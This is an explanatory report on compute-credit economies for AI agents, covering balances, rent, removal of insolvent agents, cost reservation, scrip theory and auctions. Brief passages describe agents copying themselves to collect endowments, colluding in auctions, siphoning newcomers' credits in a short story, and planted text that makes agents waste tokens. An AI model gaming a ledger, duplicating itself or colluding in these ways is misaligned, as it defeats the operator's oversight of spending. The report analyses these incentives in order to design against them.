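# Compute credits for AI agents: earning, insolvency and the removal of agents that underperform

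## What a credit economy for AI agents is

In a credit economy for AI agents, each agent has an account that it uses to pay for computation and refills by doing work that somebody accepts. An agent that runs out of credits stops permanently, and a new one often takes its place. Like any budget, this system limits spending, but it also selects, over time, for agents that earn more than they spend. The selection is harder to get right, because an agent's balance can fall either because the agent has got worse or because a good agent has had a run of bad luck.

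### Agents, tokens and the cost of a step

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) running in a loop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model repeatedly calls tools, choosing each call based on its task and what has happened so far. A tool may be a search engine, a file editor or an email account.

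Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. In the systems described here, agents buy tokens with a separate unit, the credit. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls tokens themselves the currency of the AI economy, but that stretches the word, since tokens can't be saved and spent later.

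Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do because the model keeps no memory between calls, and the program around it resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the first step sends 2,000 tokens and the fiftieth sends 100,000. Over fifty steps the agent pays for about 2.5 million input tokens, although the history itself is only 100,000 tokens long. Providers discount repeated text, but input still dominated the bill when Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. A problem took on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

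The bill also varies widely between runs. On the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and the expensive runs contained many repeated views and edits of the same file. Models also forecast their own consumption poorly. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and the forecasts were too low. An operator may do better with averages, since *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that the distribution of costs over repeated runs can be predicted with little compute. The cost of a single run is still hard to predict, so part of what any ledger deducts from an agent is due to chance.

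### The ledger

A credit economy makes paying this bill a condition of carrying on. A compute credit is a unit of account that an agent spends on computation, such as model calls, tool calls or storage. When the operator (the person or organisation running the system) creates an agent, the agent receives an endowment of credits, and whatever it holds at a given moment is its balance. Usage charges depend on what the agent does. Rent is a charge that every agent pays per period, whether or not it acts. At the end of each period the operator's software computes

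new balance = old balance + income − usage charges − rent

and removes the agent if the new balance falls below a removal threshold, often zero. Income here means payments for accepted work, minus any fines, plus credits from other agents where the rules allow transfers. It can therefore be negative. "Earning" and "paying" are bookkeeping terms: software adds to a number or subtracts from it, and the agent may not even have access to the figure.

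Published systems use nearly the same rule. *ClawCoin* (2026), a design for a cryptocurrency that agents would use among themselves, sets an agent's next balance to its present balance plus revenue minus operating cost. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) gives a fuller version with numbers. Its worlds contain six agents, each starting with 38 units. An agent pays 3 units a day in rent and 0.08 for every call to its model. Three cybersecurity puzzles appear each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solves them. Agents may also give units to one another.

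In such a world, an agent that made no calls would run out of credits on the thirteenth day. In the main experiment, agents averaged about 23 calls a day, which added about 1.9 units to each agent's daily cost, so an agent with no income would run out on the eighth day. The puzzles offered 70 units a day, enough to cover the six agents' combined daily costs of about 29, but the agents solved too few of them and earned about 1.2 units each per day.

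Rent and usage charges push in different directions. A usage charge makes activity expensive. Without rent, an agent could then keep its place indefinitely by doing nothing. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, scale the usage charge to the model:

charge = 0.015 × tokens generated × √(model size)

Size here is roughly the model's parameter count in billions, so 1,000 tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 units for a model of size 9. An agent that chooses to sit out a round pays a flat fee of 10 units. This fee is similar to rent in the sense above, except that an agent that takes a job does not pay it.

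The threshold can also be a number of missed payments. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson gave an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine, charged it $2 a day, and ended the run once it had failed to pay for ten days in a row. An agent that never bought or sold anything could have paid the fee for 250 days. The agent's tokens did not come out of the $500, so *Vending-Bench* has an endowment, rent and a form of insolvency, but no charge for computation.

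### Caps, allowances and credit economies

Plenty of systems attach a spending figure to an agent without being credit economies. Take an agent whose steps cost 10 credits each.

Under a budget cap, the operator sets a limit of 1,000 credits for a task. The agent halts after at most 100 steps, whether or not it has finished, and the next task starts with a fresh limit. Nothing the agent does can raise the limit. *Vending-Bench* has a similar cap alongside its dollar ledger, limiting each run to 2,000 messages.

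Under an allowance, the agent receives 1,000 credits every Monday, regardless of how well it worked the week before. If it has spent them by Thursday, it waits until the next Monday for more.

Under a credit economy, the agent receives 1,000 credits once and must earn any more it needs. If a report takes 20 steps, which cost 200 credits, and an accepted report pays 300, an agent whose reports all pass gains 100 credits per report. If only half pass, it loses an average of 50 credits per report and uses up its initial credits after about twenty reports. Failure can therefore lead to the agent's removal, whereas under a cap the agent loses only the task it failed.

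Whether a system is a credit economy depends on what happens to agents that run out of credits. Four of Zhang and Shang's worlds don't meet this criterion. Their agents still had balances and could transfer them, but an empty balance no longer stopped an agent from acting, and every agent reached the final day. *The Energy Society* is a less clear case. An agent at zero shuts down, but a donation from another agent can restart it, so running out is only a suspension unless nobody donates.

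### Where the idea comes from

The proposal is much older than language models. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, described agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which every object (their term for a program or part of one, of any size) bears the cost of its own activity. The owners of machines charge objects for processor time and storage, the objects pass these costs on to whatever they serve, perhaps with a royalty added, and the person at the end of the chain pays. A companion paper, Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), described the mechanisms. Processes bid for slices of processor time, and landlords let out storage at rents set by auction. An object that others rely on collects retainer fees from them and pays its rent, while an object that nothing relies on has no income and is evicted.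 This solved a known problem, in which useless programs on several companies' machines form a ring, pointing only to each other, and so look as if they are in use. The ring as a whole earns nothing but still owes rent, so it goes broke. Miller and Drexler also discuss an earlier scheme by I. E. Sutherland in which users bid for computer time with tokens that they held according to their priority, which were closer to an allowance than to earned income. They did not claim that anyone had built an agoric system, since programmers had managed without one and in small systems the accounting would cost more than it saved. The objection about accounting costs is much weaker for language-model agents, because a single step costs far more than the ledger entry that records it. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were running agents that had endowments, paid rent and were shut down when their balance reached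 zero.

### How far it is a market

A credit economy takes three features from markets: computation has a price, an agent's income depends on somebody accepting its work, and agents that cannot cover their costs are removed.

In other respects, these systems resemble a real economy less than the vocabulary suggests. The operator issues the credits, writes the test for acceptable work, sets the rent and picks the threshold. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, new units are created only when an automatic checker confirms a solution, and the experimenters chose the reward of 34 units for the hardest puzzle. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their agents neither trade nor set prices, and the paper likens the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that copies and varies its best candidates, which are chosen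 here by an economic score.

What an agent's removal shows depends on whether an auction or the operator sets the rent. In Drexler and Miller's scheme an auction sets it, so an object that cannot pay loses its place to something that has bid more for the space, and its eviction is evidence of a better use. If nothing else wants the space, the rent falls to zero and the object can stay. Where the operator fixes the rent, an agent can go bankrupt while the machine it ran on stands idle. Its removal then shows only that it failed to meet the operator's standard. That may be a good reason to remove it, but it is an administrative reason, and calling the removal a bankruptcy does not make it a market judgment.

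Some designs come closer to a real economy by letting agents earn money from outsiders. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The little evidence available suggests that this is hard. *OpenLife* (2026) kept a handful of agents running on their own budgets, and the first income from outside the experimenters' own tasks came around day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had put on sale. An agent with outside income also depends on prices that its operator does not control, so the same dollar balance may buy different amounts of computation from month to month. Whoever controls the server can still switch the agent off, however much money it has.

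### A running example

The simplest useful case has no usage charges and no rent. An agent starts with 1,000 credits. Each round, it answers one question and receives 100 credits whether or not the answer is right, but it is fined 500 credits if the answer is wrong. The operator removes the agent when its balance drops below zero. These numbers come from an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

A right answer therefore adds 100 credits and a wrong one takes away 400. For an agent that answers correctly with probability *p*, the average change per round is

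100 − 500 × (1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 400

which is zero when *p* is 0.8. An agent with 80% accuracy breaks even. At 90% it gains 50 credits a round, and at 70% it loses 50, a rate at which the endowment covers twenty rounds.

The operator sets the break-even point, even if only implicitly. With a payment *w*, a fine *f* and other costs *c* per round, it is 1 − (*w* − *c*)/*f*. Adding a rent of 20 credits to the example raises it from 80% to 84%. Doubling the fine instead raises it to 90%, so an agent that had been gaining 50 credits a round would only break even.

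The rule also works as a limit on wrong answers. After *n* rounds with *k* wrong answers, the balance is 1,000 + 100*n* − 500*k*, which stays at or above zero as long as *k* is no more than 2 + *n*/5. The agent can make two mistakes at the start and one more for every five rounds. Whether it survives therefore depends on when the mistakes occur as well as how many there are. Three wrong answers at the start take the balance to 600, then 200, then −200, and the agent is removed. The same three mistakes spread evenly over fifteen rounds leave it with the 1,000 credits it started with.

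Luck can also move an agent's balance well above or below the average. If answers are independent, about 7 in 100 agents with 90% accuracy will have lost credits after ten rounds, and about 15 in 100 agents with 70% accuracy will have gained some.

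## Issuing, metering and spending credits

In the running example computation is free, so the operator's software updates each balance only once a round. When agents pay for their tokens, the software has to decide whether to allow a call before anyone knows what it will cost. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which presents a framework for limiting what agents may consume, points out that providers generally report a call's full usage only after the model has finished writing. The paper opens with the example of a team that set no limits. Two of the team's agents got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification, which ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000.

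### Holding the maximum cost before a call

Checking the balance before each call does not prevent overspending when an agent makes several calls at once, because a check does not set any credits aside. Suppose an agent has 100 credits and sends five requests together, each of which could cost up to 40. The software checks the balance five times, finds 100 credits each time and allows all five requests. If they cost 25, 30, 35, 30 and 30 credits, the agent has spent 150 and its balance is −50.

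The remedy is to reserve the most that a call could cost before sending it, then charge the actual cost and release the rest. The software can work out the maximum in advance, because it can count the tokens in the request and set a limit on the length of the reply. Here is the same agent under this rule:

| Event | Spent | Held | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Calls 1 and 2 reserve 40 each | 0 | 80 | 20 |
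| Call 3 needs 40 and has to wait | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Call 1 settles at 25 | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Call 2 settles at 30 | 55 | 0 | 45 |
| Call 3 reserves 40 | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| Call 3 settles at 35 | 90 | 0 | 10 |

Calls 4 and 5 never start, and the three columns add up to 100 at every step. The software must check for available credits and reserve them in one indivisible operation, or it could still reserve the same credits for two calls.

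*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) uses this procedure against attackers who plant text that makes an agent waste tokens. Every call passes through a gateway, a program outside the agent's control. The gateway reserves the maximum the call could use, sends the request, records the actual use from the provider's receipt, and hands over the result only after verifying it. A failed call is still charged for what it used. Spending can exceed the overall cap only if a call uses more than its reservation, and the gateway ends the run if a receipt shows this. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other route to the model.

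A crash in the middle of a call makes it unclear whether the provider ran the request. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs. The system releases a reservation in full only when it can confirm that the request never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. An agent can therefore be charged 40 credits for a reply it never received. Zhang's ledger also counts a call and its automatic retries as one unit, so its totals may not match the provider's bill.

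Reservation requires agents to have more credits than they spend. An agent that makes three successive calls, each of which could cost 40 credits but actually costs 30, spends 90 credits. It needs to start with 100, because before the third call it has spent 60 and must still hold 40. An agent with 35 credits cannot make such a call, although 35 would probably have covered it. It is stuck with a positive balance, so a rule that treats zero as the point of insolvency would not count it as insolvent. The operator can reduce the reservation by setting a shorter limit on replies, but this may cut some of them off.

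### Budgets that agents pass on

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, and each of those needs a budget too. Ye and Tan's conservation rule is that the agents working under a budget *B* may not together consume more than *B*:

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*

Ye and Tan suggest that an agent keep back 10–15% of its tokens for coordination and surprises. If an agent with 100,000 tokens keeps back 10% and divides the rest equally among three workers, each gets 30,000. Shares can also follow the estimated difficulty of each part of the task or the workers' requests. If one worker finishes after using 18,000 tokens, its unused 12,000 return to the reserve, which then holds 22,000 for any worker that runs short. A worker can divide its 30,000 among helpers in the same way, so adding more levels does not raise the total. Zhang enforces a similar limit by applying each charge to the agent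 that incurred it and to every agent above it.

Capping agents' allotments caps total spending only if every agent stays within its allotment. Ye and Tan tested this with a researcher, an analyst and a reporter working on 50 topics. The allotments never added up to more than the parent's budget, but a correct check in the code guarantees that, so the result confirms that the program works and provides little evidence about agents. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it, because the software measured use after each action. Reserving the maximum number of tokens a call could use before making it would have prevented the overrun.

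In the paper's test on 70 programming problems, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and running reports of what they had used. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The token limit probably had nothing to do with this, because no run can have reached it. A single run of 50,000 tokens would have pushed the variance across the 70 runs to about 30 million, and the reported variance is 10.1 million. The saving must have come from the lower cap on rounds, the reports, or both, but the test was not designed to separate their effects. The pairs with contracts solved 37 problems, compared with 42 for the pairs without. That difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), though 70 problems are too few to rule out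 a real loss.

Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. On 24 exercises in writing crisis messages, agents whose contract set a quality target and a cap on rounds used 23% fewer tokens than agents without a contract, with no detectable difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning effort solved 86%, and the same model with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning solved 70%. The model ran out of time on 10% of the puzzles with the 90-second limit and 26% with the 30-second limit. If those timeouts count as failures, it was right on about 95% of the puzzles it finished in both settings, and the lower score came mainly from runs that were cut short.

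A similar rule can govern payments for work. *EpochX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where people and agents post jobs for one another. The platform locks the reward when somebody posts a job, so nobody can offer credits they do not have. An agent that takes a job and splits it up cannot promise more for the parts than the whole job pays. The platform releases the credits only when the customer accepts the result. The evidence so far consists of a few cases. In one, the customer rejected a commissioned academic paper, and the agent revised it with further tools before getting paid. Such an agent needs enough credits to cover its computation until the customer accepts the work, even if the job is profitable in the end.

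### Whether agents can forecast their costs

An agent that chooses its own jobs has to compare the pay with the likely cost. Bai and colleagues found that models forecast their token use badly before starting. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether forecasts improve once work has begun. They let five models complete tasks without a budget limit and recorded every step and its cost. They then replayed each recording to the same model up to a given step, told it what it had used so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for the remaining cost or to say that the task had become impossible. They scored each answer against the rest of the recorded run. Using recordings kept the tokens spent on forecasting separate from the cost of the task.

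The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that require several searches, real software problems, and a simulated warehouse in which the model managed money, time and storage space over 24 weeks. Each model did 128 runs of each task, or 64 for the software problems.

Models that did well at the tasks were not reliably good at forecasting them. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between the two, but the figure is rough. In one place the paper uses it for how often the true cost fell inside the forecast range, and in another for how well the model judged whether it would succeed. The warehouse task has no success rate, so the figure covers at most 15 combinations of model and task, and with so few the true correlation could be near zero or fairly strong. Individual comparisons are more informative. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success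 rate, 75.8%, but its ranges contained the true cost 23.1% of the time, against 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved fewer questions.

Forecasts were more often too low than too high for all 20 combinations of model and task. On runs that went on to fail, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had gone, and most warnings came in the last fifth. In a credit economy, an agent this optimistic will accept jobs that lose credits and persist with them too long.

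Even when the warning comes late, stopping a run the first time the model calls it impossible would cut the tokens used by failed runs by 28% to 64%, depending on the model, and lower overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Almost none of the saving came from the search questions, where runs were too short for a warning to help. Training improved judgments of feasibility more than estimates of cost. A small model trained on Sokoban went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at judging feasibility, while the share of its estimated ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47%. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score on another.

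An operator can also forecast spending without the agent. In the warehouse, projecting the average spending so far onto the remaining steps often predicted total cost as well as the models did, though not storage. Chen and colleagues set each subtask's budget by taking a value near the top of the range that completed subtasks had needed and adding a margin.

### How many credits to issue

Everything so far concerns credits that agents already hold. The operator also decides how many exist. With a fixed stock, it issues credits once and agents pass them around. With continual issue, it keeps creating them, and the total changes each period by

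endowments + grants + pay for work − usage charges − rent − fines − expired credits

The agents' combined net income can be negative even if every agent works well by its own standards. In Zhang and Shang's main experiment, the six agents together were losing roughly 22 units a day at the start. Some of them had to run out, and moving units between them could only change which ones did.

The theory of scrip systems deals with a fixed stock of credits, where scrip is an artificial currency valid only inside one system. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) introduces the subject with a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill, whose members paid each other in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. At first there were too few coupons, so couples saved them, went out less and looked for sitting jobs, but a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out.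 The cooperative issued more coupons and activity recovered, but it kept issuing them until most couples had plenty and those who wanted an evening out could find nobody willing to sit.

In their model, one agent in each round wants a job done and needs one credit to pay for it. Other agents can volunteer, and the system picks one of them at random. The buyer gains more from the job than the worker loses by doing it. In the equilibrium they study, each agent volunteers only while its holdings are below some personal threshold. Adding credits at first makes everybody better off on average, because fewer agents are out of credits when they need something. Past a critical amount, the system crashes, and nobody gains anything because no agent volunteers and no job gets done.

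The collapse is complete because credits are worth earning only if other agents will accept them for work later. Suppose 100 agents each stop volunteering once they hold 5 credits. With 300 credits in circulation, many agents hold fewer than 5, so some will still take jobs. With 500, every agent can hold 5 at once, and then nobody works. Since credits no longer buy anything, agents lower their thresholds too, and the exchange does not restart on its own. The best number of credits is therefore just below the amount that causes collapse, so overestimating that amount even slightly can produce the worst outcome.

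The scarcity of credits depends on the number of credits per agent, and so on the size of the population as well as the stock of credits. Adding agents to a fixed stock makes credits scarcer. Replacing bankrupt agents with newly funded ones makes credits more plentiful if agents pay only each other, because the credits that the old agents lost are still in circulation. If ten of 100 agents go broke and each replacement brings 1,000 new credits, the stock grows by 10,000. The operator can correct for this by changing the price of a job instead of the stock, since Kash and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, or it can let auctions set the price.

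Most credit economies for AI agents differ from this model in ways that weaken the result. The operator buys much of the work, so a credit keeps its value even if other agents stop accepting it. Rent also drains an idle agent's balance, which eventually gives it a reason to work again. It also has not been established that language models work less when they hold more credits. A surplus instead does harm by making removal meaningless. In the running example, an endowment of 10,000 credits instead of 1,000 would keep an agent with 70% accuracy going for about 200 rounds instead of 20. If the endowment is too small, two early mistakes can bankrupt an agent that would have done well.

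### Hoarding and expiry

In the scrip model, hoarders have the same effect as removing money, and altruists, who work without pay, have the same effect as adding it. An earlier version, *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007), defines hoarders as agents that never request anything and keep what they earn. But hoarders can also prevent the crash that a large stock of money would otherwise cause, because they go on working however much they hold. An operator who issues more credits to make up for hoarding is relying on the hoarders not to start spending.

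An operator can limit hoarding by making credits lapse after a set time or by charging a percentage of each balance. If the running example includes a charge of 2% per round, an agent with 90% accuracy, which gains an average of 50 credits a round before the charge, stops growing its balance at around 2,500 credits, where the charge is also 50. An agent with 82% accuracy gains only 10 a round before the charge, so its balance settles near 500, where two wrong answers in a row remove it. Good agents need savings to survive bad luck, so a rule against hoarding also removes some agents worth keeping. Credits that lapse also encourage agents to spend them before the deadline, whether or not the computation is useful.

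In the scrip model, agents that pool their credits can keep buying when one of them runs out, and agents outside the pool usually benefit too. Kash and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider some form of loan. In a system that removes insolvent agents, however, pooling can keep a failing agent running on its partners' earnings, which makes its balance a less informative measure of its own performance.

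### Copies and renamed agents

If every new agent receives an endowment, an agent can profit by copying itself and collecting the copy's credits. With an endowment of 1,000 credits and a copying cost of 50, it gains 950 each time. Researchers call such extra identities sybils. Kash and colleagues show that an agent can benefit from sybils even without an endowment, because an agent that appears several times in the list of volunteers gets picked more often. The first few copies bring most of that benefit, so a moderate cost per identity keeps their number small. A moderate cost would do little against an endowment, because the hundredth copy earns as much as the first. To remove the profit, creating a copy would have to cost at least as much as the endowment.

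One way to close the gap is to attach the grant to the job. Chen and colleagues fix the list of subtasks before a run starts, and each subtask can receive its ordinary budget only once. Retrying it, restarting, changing plan or renaming the agent brings no further credits, because the ledger tracks grants by subtask, whichever agent makes the request. Interrupted subtasks can draw on a separate recovery pool, which they all share and which is never refilled, with a limit on the number of attempts in the whole run. This suits operators who know the jobs in advance. Chen and colleagues designed it to protect against outsiders who feed the agent misleading text, and they assume that no one can add subtasks. If agents could create their own funded jobs, they could get extra credits by adding jobs instead of taking on new identities.

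Alternatively, the parent pays for its offspring. When an agent in Zhang's system branches off a copy from a saved state, the software reserves the copy's budget out of the current parent's. If a parent with 1,000 credits makes three copies, the four agents have 1,000 credits between them. Copying then makes sense only if the copies earn back what they spend. But the rule covers only agents whose parentage the operator can see. In a marketplace open to outside agents, a newcomer may be a stranger or an existing member's tenth account, and it is hard to tell which because two copies of one model look much alike. An operator there can make the endowment non-transferable and spendable only on computation, so that a fake account can't pass its credits to the member who opened it.

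### Newcomers' grants in a work of fiction

*The Terrarium* (Biddulph, 2026), a short story, imagines a society of 12,731 AI agents that exists to solve open mathematical problems. The story is not evidence of how real agents would behave, but its grant rules are specific enough to check. A new agent starts with 10,000 credits and receives another 1,000 in each of its first 100 periods. Running as configured costs it 2,500 credits per period, so it loses 1,500 per period and runs out in the seventh.

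A working newcomer collects only about 7,000 credits from a stream worth 100,000 before it loses the rest. An idle newcomer spends almost nothing and collects the full amount. The rules reward newcomers for existing, and they make an idle newcomer's account worth far more than a working one's to anyone who can access it.

In the story, established groups use contracts that replace a newcomer's program with one that forwards its credits to a senior member, who uses them to run the group's own processes. The newcomer stays switched off for 100 periods. Credits from two and a half such accounts are enough to run one agent full time. The character who explains the practice, a recruiter for a rival venture, says the group later pays the newcomer more than the forwarded credits were worth. Most newcomers then fail to start anything of their own and give what is left to a group. Checks against duplicate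 accounts would not detect this practice, because nobody has broken a rule or faked an identity.

A different payment schedule would remove much of the incentive. The operator could issue the full grant of 110,000 credits at 2,500 per period, restrict them to the newcomer's own computation, and let unspent credits lapse. A working newcomer could then keep going for 44 periods instead of 7, and an idle one would have nothing to forward. A group could still get a newcomer to run the group's programs on the newcomer's account. To prevent that, the operator would have to judge whose work a program was doing, and ledgers don't record this.

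## Market prices compared with a central scheduler

When agents want more computation than the operator can supply, the operator needs a way to choose which of them get it, even if it charges for compute. It can use a central scheduler, a program that assigns compute based on the operator's estimates of what each agent's work is worth, or an auction, in which compute goes to the agents that bid the most credits. A credit economy works with either method, since agents can pay a fixed charge for whatever a scheduler assigns them.

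### The standard both methods aim at

Market prices and central schedulers are both ways to approximate marginal allocation, which means giving the next token to the agent for which it adds the most expected value. Suppose an operator has 1,000 tokens to spare. Giving them to one agent would raise its chance of finishing a 300-credit report from 50% to 60%, while giving them to another would raise its chance of finishing a 200-credit report from 20% to 40%. The first use adds 30 credits on average and the second adds 40, so the tokens should go to the second agent, even though it is less likely to finish. Further tokens for the same agent usually add less and less. The allocation is optimal when moving tokens between agents no longer raises the expected total.

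*Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) reports a proposal by Zhu to build whole AI systems around this comparison, from choosing a model to training new ones. Wu and Deng object that measuring exactly what some tokens contribute would require comparing the results with and without them, which is usually impractical while a user is waiting. They propose that any such system must give up some detail, speed or accuracy in its allocation.

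The rule also fails when gains come in lumps. If a job needs 5,000 tokens and produces nothing of value until it is finished, the first 1,000 add nothing, so a scheduler that evaluates only the next 1,000 never starts it. The scheduler has to compare whole jobs.

### The argument for prices

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because each person holds a small part of it, and that prices let people act on knowledge they don't have themselves. Applied to compute, the argument has four premises:

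1. The agents, between them, know what compute is worth, and the operator does not.
2. The agents' bids reveal what they know.
3. Running a market costs less than collecting the same knowledge centrally.
4. Agents change what they do when prices change.

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) made a similar case for computer networks, where data is scattered and changes too quickly for a central controller to collect it all. The argument applies less well to copies of one language model. Two copies with the same instructions start out knowing the same things, and what they learn afterwards reaches them mostly as text, which an operator that owns all the agents can log and read. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, and that this could let firms that coordinate work internally grow much larger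 than human ones.

An operator that has its agents' logs still has to interpret them. If 100 agents each have a history of 100,000 tokens, reading them all takes 10 million tokens, and the resulting estimates start to go out of date as soon as the agents take another step. Some providers hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which leaves gaps in the logs, and an operator that admits other people's agents may have no logs for them. Under a single owner, knowledge is dispersed mainly in the sense that reading it takes a lot of compute. The case for prices depends on agents judging their own prospects more accurately, or with less compute, than a scheduler could.

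### Whether bids reveal value

If agents can claim any value for their work without spending credits, the claims soon become useless. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* (Lai, 2005) simulated ten users sharing one processor. Each task had a size, a value and a deadline, and was worth nothing if it finished late. The processor divided its time according to weights that the users attached to their tasks. When users set the weights honestly, the total benefit stayed high even under heavy load. When they all claimed the maximum, it fell to zero, because the processor spread its time over tasks that then missed their deadlines. Lai then gave each user an income of one credit per second, which they could save, and divided the time according to the credits they spent, which returned the total benefit to the level reached with honest weights.

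So the market did no better than honest reporting without a market. It solves the problem of exaggeration, and an operator whose agents are honest can just ask them how much their tasks are worth. The simulation also favours the market in two ways. Lai programmed the users to spend more on more valuable tasks, which guaranteed that their bids would be informative. And the scheme that collapsed scheduled tasks poorly. Running them one at a time would have let some finish, even if the scheduler had known nothing about their value.

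### Three agents and two slots

Suppose the operator has two slots of compute, each enough for one job, and agents A, B and C could use a slot to produce work worth 90, 60 and 40 credits. Under a uniform price, the two highest bidders win and both pay the highest losing bid. If the agents bid what a slot is worth to them, A and B win, each pays 40, and the slots produce 150 credits of work, the most possible. No agent could gain by bidding differently. If C bid 70, it would win but pay B's losing bid of 60 for a slot worth 40. If B bid 30, it would lose a slot it could have had for 40. The operator can also see from the price that a third slot would add 40 credits of work.

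Now suppose a scheduler assigns the slots, and its estimate for each agent is equally likely to be 30 credits too high or 30 too low, independently of the others. There are then eight equally likely cases. In five of them it chooses A and B and gets 150, the same as the auction. In two it overrates C and underrates B, so it chooses A and C and gets 130. In the last it underrates A and overrates B and C, so it chooses B and C and gets 100. The average is 138.75, which is 11.25 less than the auction.

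Bidding is not free, however. If each agent spends *b* credits on tokens to work out its bid, and the scheduler's estimates cost nothing, the results are:

| Method | Average value, less the cost of bidding |
|---|---|
| Auction, agents know their values | 150 − 3*b* |
| Scheduler, estimates off by 15 | 145 |
| Scheduler, estimates off by 30 | 138.75 |
| Auction, agents' own estimates off by 30 | 138.75 − 3*b* |
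| Auction, agents know their values but B has only 35 credits | 130 − 3*b* |

The auction does better than the scheduler whose estimates are off by 30 as long as a bid costs less than 3.75 credits. If the scheduler's errors shrink to 15, that limit drops to about 1.67. If the agents misjudge their own work as badly as the scheduler does, the auction produces the same allocations on average and wastes the cost of the bids.

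The last row shows a weakness peculiar to credit economies. B can't bid more than it holds, so C wins the slot, although B would have made better use of it. If B's balance is low because of earlier bad luck, that bad luck makes the current allocation worse. A scheduler can avoid this by ignoring balances when it assigns the slot.

Hadfield and Koh warn that prices may stop being informative if agents' mistakes are biased or correlated, as the mistakes of copies are likely to be. If all three agents in this example overbid by 30, A and B still win, but the price rises to 70. B then pays 70 for a slot worth 60, and the operator may buy a third slot for up to 70 credits when it is worth only 40. The allocation also goes wrong if the error affects only some jobs, such as when every copy overrates its chances on programming tasks.

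Honest bidding is also the best strategy only under restrictive conditions. Suppose A could use both slots, with the second worth 70 to it. If it bid honestly, it would win both at B's price of 60 each and gain 40 credits. If it asked for only one, the price would fall to C's 40 and A would gain 50. The slots would then produce 150 credits of work instead of 160. Agents can also collude. In *COALESCE*, a framework for agents that hire one another, Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) note this weakness in the family of auctions that includes the example's uniform-price auction. If A paid C 10 credits to stay out, the price would fall to zero and C would earn credits for doing nothing. And when auctions repeat, an agent has to consider what its credits could buy next time, so its best bid may differ from the slot's current value.

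### What bidding costs

*b* depends mostly on how the agent produces its bid. A separate call that resends a 100,000-token history uses about as much compute as a step of work. In a fifty-step run that adds 2,000 tokens per step, one such call at the end increases the input by about 4%, while a call before every step roughly doubles it. Losing bidders use these extra tokens too. An agent can avoid most of them by including its bid in a reply it is already writing.

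A scheduler that uses a model to read every agent's history needs about as much compute as separate bids would. It needs little compute only if it relies on simple statistics, such as how often a customer has accepted each agent's work, or on short trials in which it repeatedly drops the weaker half of the candidates (successive halving). In practice, the choice is therefore often between bids and rough estimates, as in the example.

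Agents also spend tokens on coordinating with each other, which He and colleagues treat as a transaction cost, the economist's term for the cost of making a deal rather than doing the work. Bhatt and colleagues report that messages can congest large systems that use the contract net, an older protocol in which a manager announces each task and contractors send offers.

Under posted pricing, the operator announces a price and each agent decides whether to buy, so agents don't need to bid. Lai objects that no fixed price suits varying demand, because slots go unused when demand is low and the price is too high, and when demand is high the operator can't tell which of the willing buyers values a slot most. The operator can reduce both problems by raising the price whenever agents request more slots than exist and lowering it when slots are idle.

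### Whether agents respond to prices

Prices improve the use of compute only if agents react to them, for instance by postponing work or switching to a smaller model. Bhatt and colleagues tested software that decides whether an agent should do a subtask itself or hire a cheaper agent. On 240 real tasks, the software cut costs by 20.3% when it sometimes chose at random, but by only 1.9% when it always followed its own cost comparison. The random choices presumably led to cheaper options that the comparison had ruled out. These are the developers' own figures, and the reduction in their earlier simulations was 41.8%. Because a fixed algorithm made the decisions, the test does not show how language models themselves respond to prices.

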